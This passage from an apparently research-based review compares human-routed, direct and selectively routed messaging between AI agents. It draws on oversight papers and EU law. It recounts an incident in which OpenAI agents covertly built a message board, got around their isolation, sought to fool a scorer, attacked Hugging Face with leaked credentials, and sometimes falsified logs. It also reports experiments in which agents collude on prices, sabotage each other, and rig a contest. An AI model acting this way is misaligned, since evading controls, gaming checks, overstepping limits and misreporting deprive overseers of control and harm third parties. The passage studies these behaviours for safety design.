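*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) goes further and argues that, when there are many actions to review, approving every one catches fewer problems than auditing a sample, provided the agents work within firm limits. Its conditions for letting an agent act without approval include that someone can reverse the action, something independent of the agent can check the result, and the decision can't wait for a competent review. The Fermat agents met the first two conditions, but the charity's agents meet only the first, and they stop meeting it once the page is public.

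### How a message reaches a person

Software needs rules for deciding what to send to a person, and existing designs mostly sort actions rather than messages. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a program that rates each action by whether someone could undo it and how much damage it could do. The program blocks anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. A case missing from both lists therefore causes an extra interruption instead of an unseen mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes an option for medium risks, in which the user gets a notice and has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel.

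Companies typically write the approval step into each application, so the rules vary and the records end up scattered. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a separate service that all of a company's agents call when they need a decision. The company defines when a person gets involved, who that person is, what they do, and where the request reaches them. At the charity, it would work like this:

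1. The publishing agent reaches a step that meets one of the conditions, in this case publication, and pauses. It sends the service a structured request with the proposed action, the state of the task, its confidence and any constraints. The request includes a rubric, which is a set of criteria for approving, rejecting or deferring the action.
2. The service compares the request with the rubric and can look up missing facts in the charity's other systems. If the criteria don't call for a person, the service answers by itself.
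3. Otherwise, the service works out who is responsible for such decisions, perhaps the charity's editor, and contacts them through a channel such as Slack or email.
4. The editor approves the page, rejects it or sends a correction. The service records the outcome and whether a person or software decided.
5. The agent gets the answer, either by asking the service at intervals or by having given it an address to reply to, and resumes work.

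The charity could use this service for messages by treating "send this finding to the writing agent" as an action that might need approval. Cheng and Cheng also suggest building approval requests into standards like Agent2Agent, so that agents from different suppliers could all pause for a person in the same way. They don't report testing the design.

A working system would also need a rule for what the agents do until the editor answers. *Relic* (2026) lists the options. The agents can wait, slow down, carry on, or put off only the irreversible steps. The charity's writing agent could work on a second page while the editor considers the first. The agent must also not change a page after the editor approves it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes software that carries out only the exact act the person approved.

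Cheng and Cheng expect the company to adjust its rules over time. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, software might safely take over those decisions, while frequent refusals suggest the agents need tighter limits. But people who have stopped reading also approve everything. Unless the company checks how carefully people read, it could mistake their inattention for the agents' reliability and remove them altogether.

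### Support from researchers and governments

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. A companion report on agents concludes that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which companies should choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. For other actions, people can watch the agents work, review what they did in batches, or use AI to help with the review. Companies can relax the approval requirements once agents have proved reliable.

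This is expert opinion, informed by what companies already do, and it concerns actions more than messages. The companion report also draws on input from agent developers, who have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Still, probably few comparable groups recommend routing every exchange through a person. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) likewise advises companies to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works.

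However, reliability may be hard to show. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed the public evidence up to the end of August and found better support for the claim that agents can do a growing range of things than for the claim that they can finish tasks dependably or recover from failure. They recommend widening an agent's powers only where evidence shows, among other things, that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely.

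The most detailed advice on the reviewer's workload comes from Australia's Gradient Institute, which wrote a framework for the national government in August. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. The problem grows with each agent a company adds. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the overseers keep approving and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

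Reid and colleagues propose limiting each reviewer's workload to what they can sustainably handle in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agents, and how many planted errors they find. If the load exceeds the limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions could go through automatically, but a person should review actions that are irreversible, external or novel, have a large impact, or come with low confidence. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo actions that haven't yet taken full effect.

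A load limit would also help a human router. But a router who reaches the limit has to hold up all communication between the agents, whereas a selective system can keep delivering routine messages.

Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents under a single organisation, agents that share rules across several organisations, and agents on the open internet. The charity can decide which messages between its own three agents must go through a person. When its research agent asks the council's agent for a figure, the charity can hold the question or the answer at its own end, but it can't control how the council's agent arrives at the answer.

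### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system safely. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

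The article does not prescribe how messages travel between agents. A company could try to comply with a human router, with direct channels and monitors, or with selective routing, as long as its overseers had those abilities. Selective routing fits with matching oversight to risk, but a person who sees only selected messages may find it harder to watch for anomalies. The law does require a human check of each result in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

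A system can count as high-risk under the Act if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. The areas in Annex III include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, though not every system in them is high-risk (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The charity's web page about heating would almost certainly not be high-risk.

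Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The delay was partly because Europe's standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards companies would follow, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

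It is also unclear how regulators will test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials with real overseers. A stop button would satisfy a checklist, but Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### What the person never sees

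The main objection to selective routing is that whoever sorts the messages decides what the person never sees. *Relic*, which favours selection, concedes that aggressive filtering can hide important disagreements or make consequential decisions hard to inspect. If two of the charity's agents disagreed about the heat-pump figure and settled it between themselves, the editor would see only one figure and would not know to ask about the other.

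Selective routing would probably miss the original mistake as well. When the research agent reports 34 percent, none of the usual grounds for selection applies, because the message is internal, routine and easy to correct, and the agent has no doubts about it. The editor first sees the number in the finished page, as with an ordinary approval gate. Messages are harder to sort than actions because a rule can recognise a command that deletes files, but a wrong number looks like a correct one and its harm depends on what the recipient later does with it.

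The agents also influence which messages reach a person. In Cheng and Cheng's design, the agent starts the request and states its own confidence, but Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate theirs. If an agent misreads something and reports high confidence, its request would not count as a low-confidence case.

Selection would be easier if agents filled in fixed fields instead of writing free text, as Reid and colleagues recommend. One insurance agent, for example, might pass another a claim number, a date, an amount and the supporting documents. If the charity's agents had to state the source and intended use of every figure, software could select all the figures meant for publication. The editor would then receive the 34 percent claim early, with its source, but also every other figure meant for publication, so some of the volume that selection was supposed to remove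 would return.

Supporters have three replies to the general objection. The first is that a person can also check a random sample of the messages the software didn't select, to find out what the sorting misses. If the person reads one in 20 of these, a single bad message has a 5 percent chance of being read. If the same kind of mistake occurs 50 times, there is a 92 percent chance that the person sees at least one instance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Sampling is therefore likely to expose recurring faults but unlikely to stop a rare disaster.

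Another reply is to fix the routing rules in advance and keep them out of the agents' control. In the scheme of *Law at the Speed of AI*, an agent can't create, suppress or bypass a request for human review. If too many requests arrive, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. This prevents an agent from persuading the system to let a message skip review, but the design doesn't address how well the person judges the messages they receive.

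Fixed rules still work only as well as the categories they use. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes 220 runs in which monitors produced 10,453 findings. Rules based on severity sent 243 of them, or 2.3 percent, to people and left the other 10,210 to automatic tracking. This saves a lot of labour, but the count doesn't show whether any of the 10,210 were serious. A single monitor produced 220 of the 243, or one for every run, so people may have received much the same finding repeatedly.

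Supporters can also point to complete logs. Reid and colleagues recommend recording every agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, so that investigators can work out which agent caused a failure. Messages the editor never saw would then still be on record. But someone needs a reason to check the log, and by then the page may have been online for a month. Logs of a large team are also hard to read, because the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across many agents. Reid and colleagues suggest tools that search and summarise the logs, but then software is again choosing what a person sees.

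Selection may also make the person worse at the job. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* warns that people who get only rare and difficult cases lose the routine practice they need to handle them. Reid and colleagues propose reserving a share of the decisions for people, and random samples would give reviewers some ordinary cases too. Both remedies use some of the attention that selection saves.

### Where the three views part

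Much of the disagreement between supporters of a human router, of direct channels and of selective routing concerns matters that evidence could settle:

- What do agents do when they can message each other directly? Direct channels look better if agents mostly correct each other, and worse if they spread mistakes or make arrangements their users would reject.
- Does a hub contain errors better than a mesh? A hub can stop a bad message, but it can also send one to everybody.
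- Do people catch the errors that pass through them? A human router is of little use otherwise, and selective routing depends on the same ability for the messages it selects.
- What does volume do to review? If people who read everything stayed as alert as people who read a little, selection would save time but make nothing safer.
- How much time and output does routing cost? A delay that is tolerable for three agents could make a team of 1,000 pointless.
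- Can better design repair the weaknesses of human review, for instance by showing the evidence beside each claim or limiting the reviewer's load? If so, poor results from today's approval gates would say less about what a well-supported router could do.

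## What agents have done with direct channels

The largest documented case of AI agents writing to each other directly occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave the three investigators six days on its premises, a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.

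### How the message board began

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. OpenAI began launching agents on 7 July. It launched tens of thousands, and some could run for days. About 95 percent of those in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do.

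Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for ideas in a software store that all the agents used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July there were more than 70,000 messages and files.

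Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. The error propagated, as the charity's heat-pump figure did. The agent that started the board passed the false belief to a successor along with its notes, and the successor organised hundreds of agents around it.

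The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, as the agents hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them on the board. The next morning an agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another confirmed it, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

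### What the agents could do together

The board let agents divide up work. The successor, which had a much larger budget than the agent it replaced, gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

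This coordinator also appointed recruiters. The group could answer some questions about the scorer only through experiments that would probably ruin the run of any agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it had nothing to lose, since it had already seen its flag and the scorer would disqualify it anyway, and that the result could help hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead. A different agent, with a very large budget left, objected that it would forfeit its own chance, but eventually concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

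An agent working alone would have had no reason to run such an experiment, because it would never have seen the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period, some of their joint projects may have been a distraction, and nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison.

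The agents sometimes corrected each other. When one claimed it could predict restarts of their computing environments, others quickly showed that it was wrong. Another agent, which had gained access to an email account, asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. It dropped the idea after a different agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But the veto system was unreliable. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, and went ahead when none did.

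The agents also couldn't be sure who had written a message. On 13 July, one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A human router who knows which agent sent each message would remove this problem.

### Why so few held back

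Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and did not join.

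This doesn't show that nine in ten agents would do the same. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents took part in it. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem also wrote to each other freely, and nothing similar happened. Still, hundreds of agents abandoned their own projects within hours to join an attack that a few others had started, which they couldn't have done without hearing about the stolen credentials.

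Almost none of the agents considered telling a person. A search of all the transcripts found three to six that did, and none of them followed through. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. A human router would have given these agents someone to tell, but they didn't look for a way to report, so it is uncertain how many would have used it.

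### A barrier has to hold

If the barrier between the agents had worked, each would have had to find the credentials and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems by itself. That would probably have prevented an attack on this scale, but it wouldn't have stopped individual agents from misbehaving. OpenAI reports that on 8 May, before the board existed, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through to the internet without help.

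A rule against direct messages would have achieved very little on its own. OpenAI's design already ruled out contact between these agents, and the agents went to great lengths to get around an explicit instruction to use only the specified weakness. Routing messages through a human therefore depends on technical barriers, and a company has to keep checking that they work. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May. In early July the company took the software store offline, fixed the faults it had found and restarted the store empty. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

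People had also known about the earlier board. An internal team saw an agent using it in late May. A security alert led staff to it again on 27 June, but those on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the company revoked the agents' ability to post after an incident on 4 July, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the board or its significance at that time. A human router could make the same mistake as the on-call staff, who knew agents were exchanging messages and let the work continue.

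Training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and believes this also taught them to collaborate through improvised channels. During one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. A slow official channel could make this worse, because an agent waiting for an answer has a reason to look for a faster route. The ExploitGym agents had no official channel, so this is a conjecture.

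Anderson cites a similar case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

OpenAI now runs high-risk code in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure shouldn't give the code access to everything else. It has also expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, and reports that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This supports the case for automated monitoring, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it expanded the monitor after the incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable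 in six months. If so, a human router will also become easier to bypass unless developers can train models not to try.

The incident also weakens the argument that people can always consult the logs afterwards. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use.

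### Could a person have followed the messages?

OpenAI would have had trouble understanding the 70,000 messages even with enough staff to read them. In the first message on the main board, `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, an agent asked for ideas because no other part of its target program used the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. Wijk and colleagues thought this message would be hard to understand without more context, but other agents often seemed to grasp such messages immediately. This may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

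The investigators, who had far more context than a router would, at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the coordinator. To get through the material, they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to run AI agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These AI analysts made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying.

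The findings therefore depend a good deal on AI analysis that people could only spot-check. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, which leaves out the spring and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

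The board held about 1.2 million entries, the vast majority of them file fragments that look like strings of random characters. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but inspected far fewer.

A human router could refuse to forward messages in this form. The router also wouldn't need to understand the technical details to be alarmed when one agent asks another to accept "permadeath", as happened on the board. But even a plainly worded message can carry a meaning that its reader doesn't see. Anderson expects messages to become harder to interpret, because training agents to communicate efficiently may make their messages less readable to people.

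### Claude agents working in groups

The Hugging Face incident involved impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and very long runs, so it is weak evidence about what agents do with direct channels in ordinary work. In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments on groups of Claude agents under a wider range of conditions. The settings were artificial, and in many of them every agent was a copy of the same model. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

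In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each one. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But the independent agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company might want to use both methods.

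Each agent in that search could work well even if another missed something. Anthropic also tried a job in which agents depended on each other. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. Agents on older models proposed hundreds of changes, many of which conflicted, and then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. It made little difference whether Anthropic let the agents form their own teams, told them which teams to form, or made one of them chief executive.

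Agents can also cause trouble when they have no way to communicate. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Unable to coordinate, the agents sent requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a central forum, where agents could agree on rules, might prevent this. A human router could also pass on such an agreement, and would need to do so only once.

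Agents that can talk to each other don't always share what matters. In another experiment, groups of four chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts available to all four favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was in facts that only individual agents had. Over 400 trials per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups using other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A human router can't forward a fact that no agent mentions, but could ask each agent for all its facts before the group decides.

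Agents may also believe too much of what they read. Anthropic gave one agent reports from four scripted sources without warning it that any might be unreliable. One source sometimes lied, and the agent could have identified it by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing a route fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. Newer models generally did better, which suggests that this weakness may shrink.

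### Collusion and sabotage

To study collusion, Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", a message that a human router could have blocked. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. But the agents also colluded when Anthropic removed every direct channel, by matching prices to the penny on a public listings board. A human router wouldn't have stopped this, because the agents didn't need to send each other anything.

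In the sabotage experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials per model. Every model it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs.

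Later models reached truces more often. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of trials ended in a truce, whereas most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the trials that ended well, agents left each other notes apologising, explaining that their instructions conflicted and asking for a person to intervene. Communication helped end these conflicts, and a person who saw all three sets of instructions could have prevented them. A router who read only the messages would have learned of the problem when the agents first wrote to each other, after the sabotage had begun.

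In several trials, Mythos 5 agents writing a program in three different programming languages settled on one version by holding a contest to see which performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the work their users had asked for. A person relaying the agents' messages could have held back the proposal for a contest and asked those users first.

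## Whether a central hub contains errors better than a mesh

Agents that write to each other directly can spread a false belief, as the ExploitGym agents did, but a hub can also pass one to every agent it serves. Several research groups have compared layouts to see which handles errors better. The hub in all of their experiments was an AI model, so the results are evidence about the layout and only indirectly about how a person would act as the hub.

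### The same tasks in five layouts

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and layout with matched computing budgets. There were five layouts:

- A single agent did the whole task.
- Independent agents worked separately, and an aggregator joined their answers together without comparing them.
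- An orchestrator directed the other agents over several rounds.
- Agents in a mesh debated with each other until they reached a consensus.
- A hybrid combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents.

The measure that most favours the hub is trace-level error amplification. The table compares it with how often each layout completed its tasks. The last column divides each layout's average failure rate by the single agent's.

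| Layout | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Mesh | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

Kim and colleagues analysed the tokens in the record of each run to estimate error amplification, which is how much extra work came from failures of coordination, with a single agent set at 1. It isn't a count of wrong answers, because the single agents failed 53.4 percent of their tasks and no team could have failed 17.2 times as many. A team can also spend many tokens untangling a misunderstanding and still get the right answer. Conversely, if no agent questioned the charity's heat-pump figure, it would cause little extra work and still put a wrong number on the page.

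The failure rates, which are closer to what the charity would care about, were almost the same for the orchestrator and the mesh. Kim and colleagues put the ratio for teams somewhat higher, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but still far below 17.2. They also found that error amplification didn't help predict success once they had accounted for other measures, such as efficiency (*p* = 0.66, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05).

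The orchestrator did have an advantage with some kinds of error. Agents contradicted themselves in 9.1 percent of cases under an orchestrator and 11.5 percent in a mesh. They left out something already established in 8.3 percent of cases under an orchestrator and 11.2 percent in a mesh. The rate of numerical errors, such as mistakes in rounding or converting units, was 18.3 percent in both. The heat-pump mistake is probably closest to these numerical errors.

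Which layout did better depended on the task. On web navigation, where agents search many sites for hard-to-find information, the mesh raised the success rate from 31.8 to 34.7 percent, a relative gain of 9.2 percent. The orchestrator gained 0.2 percent. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate questions, the orchestrator improved on a single agent by 81 percent and the mesh by 75 percent.

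Every team did worse than a single agent at planning how to make objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. The hybrid did 39 percent worse, the mesh 42 percent, the orchestrator 50 percent and the independent agents 70 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and make the object. Teams had one agent find the recipe and another check the materials, which every agent could already see, and they used up their budget on messages. Routing messages through a human wouldn't make such a task more suitable for a team.

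The independent agents also had a central component, an aggregator that collected their answers without checking them, and that layout had the worst results on both measures. The orchestrator compared the agents' reasoning before combining it, while agents in the mesh challenged each other, and Kim and colleagues credit both forms of checking with reducing errors. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Software that coordinates coding agents confirms that an agent followed the procedure and declared itself finished, which doesn't establish that the work is correct.

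The models in this comparison are now more than a year old, and the best of them were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main experiments also used small teams, so they provide little evidence about a hub that serves hundreds of agents.

### A manager with eight coders

A hub can also be much less safe than an agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

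No agent could both catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and stay within the $100,000 budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95 percent would cost $108,000. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught, so treating every patient would earn a perfect score. The score therefore reflects which goal the agents favoured as well as how good their program was.

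The team used a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders couldn't message each other, but all nine agents shared a workspace for files. With Mythos Preview, the team scored about 59 points lower on safety than a single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

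Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act on a problem that each would have dealt with alone. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders at emergencies. The coders tended to stay within their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient records, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. When an agent in a team did notice, it was also less likely than an agent working alone to try to fix the problem. Some ignored the harm, argued that it didn't need fixing, or left it to another agent.

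Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This doesn't prove that those behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. On the news recommender, the same adjustment accounted for much less of the difference.

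### Why reporting to the manager wasn't enough

In one version of the experiment, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who was responsible for deciding what to do. This didn't close the gap. The reason is uncertain because Srinivasan and colleagues left these runs out of their statistical analysis, but two features probably mattered. A coder who never sees the finished program fail has nothing to report. The manager also couldn't edit files, so even after learning of a problem, the manager had to get a coder to fix it. A lack of reminders is a less likely explanation, since the instructions for this version asked for tests of the whole system.

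In another version, closer to human routing, the manager had to approve each coder's work before it counted as finished, and could ask for changes. That didn't reliably close the gap either, even when the manager was told to judge each part by its effect on the safety of the whole system. A human router would also read the work piece by piece, often before there was a finished product to test. Each part of the sepsis program could look reasonable even though the complete program sent sick patients home.

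In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one coder a safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The table shows how many points each change added to the hub-and-spoke team's safety score, with the single agent's advantage over that team for comparison.

| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Specification | Lead and specification | Single agent |
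|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54.2 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 | +59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 | +35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 | +34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 | +0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 | +4.7 |

The safety lead and the specification seem to work differently. About three-quarters of the gain from a safety lead was associated with more testing and more noticing and fixing of problems, compared with almost none of the gain from the specification. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

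The group chat, which let all nine agents write to each other, recovered most of the gap with Mythos Preview but made the team slightly worse with Opus 4.6. This weakens the case for a strict hub, since a company that banned direct messages might lose some safety with one model and nothing with another.

Srinivasan and colleagues also compared a flat team with a hierarchy on another task, writing consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. A Claude model rated the proposals for ethics on a seven-point scale. When the instructions put business first, a flat team of Opus 4.7 agents scored 0.81 points below a single agent, and a hierarchy scored 0.95 below. But many single-agent runs lacked ratings, and in the four scenarios with complete data the hierarchy did better, scoring 0.51 points below a single agent while the flat team scored 0.68 below, so the results are no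 real evidence for either layout. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead who sat outside the chain of command but had authority over the team raised the team's score above a single agent's. All of these experiments used Claude models, so other companies' models might respond differently.

### A lead who reads the messages

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person and have to share something, such as a computing budget. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The coordinator replaces the other agents instead of relaying their messages as a router does, so its results show the value of having all the information in one place more than the value of a hub.

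In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight, and the budget couldn't cover all the jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, and agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 percent. Agents without a messaging channel achieved 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

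Adding a team lead helped at every size. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice, but both kinds of team did better than teams without a lead. When the lead's instructions included ranking jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people even outperformed the coordinator. The lead considered everyone's priorities together, which no other agent had taken responsibility for, and it didn't need exclusive control to do this.

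A lead made almost no difference in another setting, where agents arranged a group meal or trip. One person would make a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The other agents sent this request to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 percent of runs, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures to test remedies. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 45.5 percent of reruns with no remedy, 47.4 percent when only a lead could place the order, and 73.1 percent when software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages.

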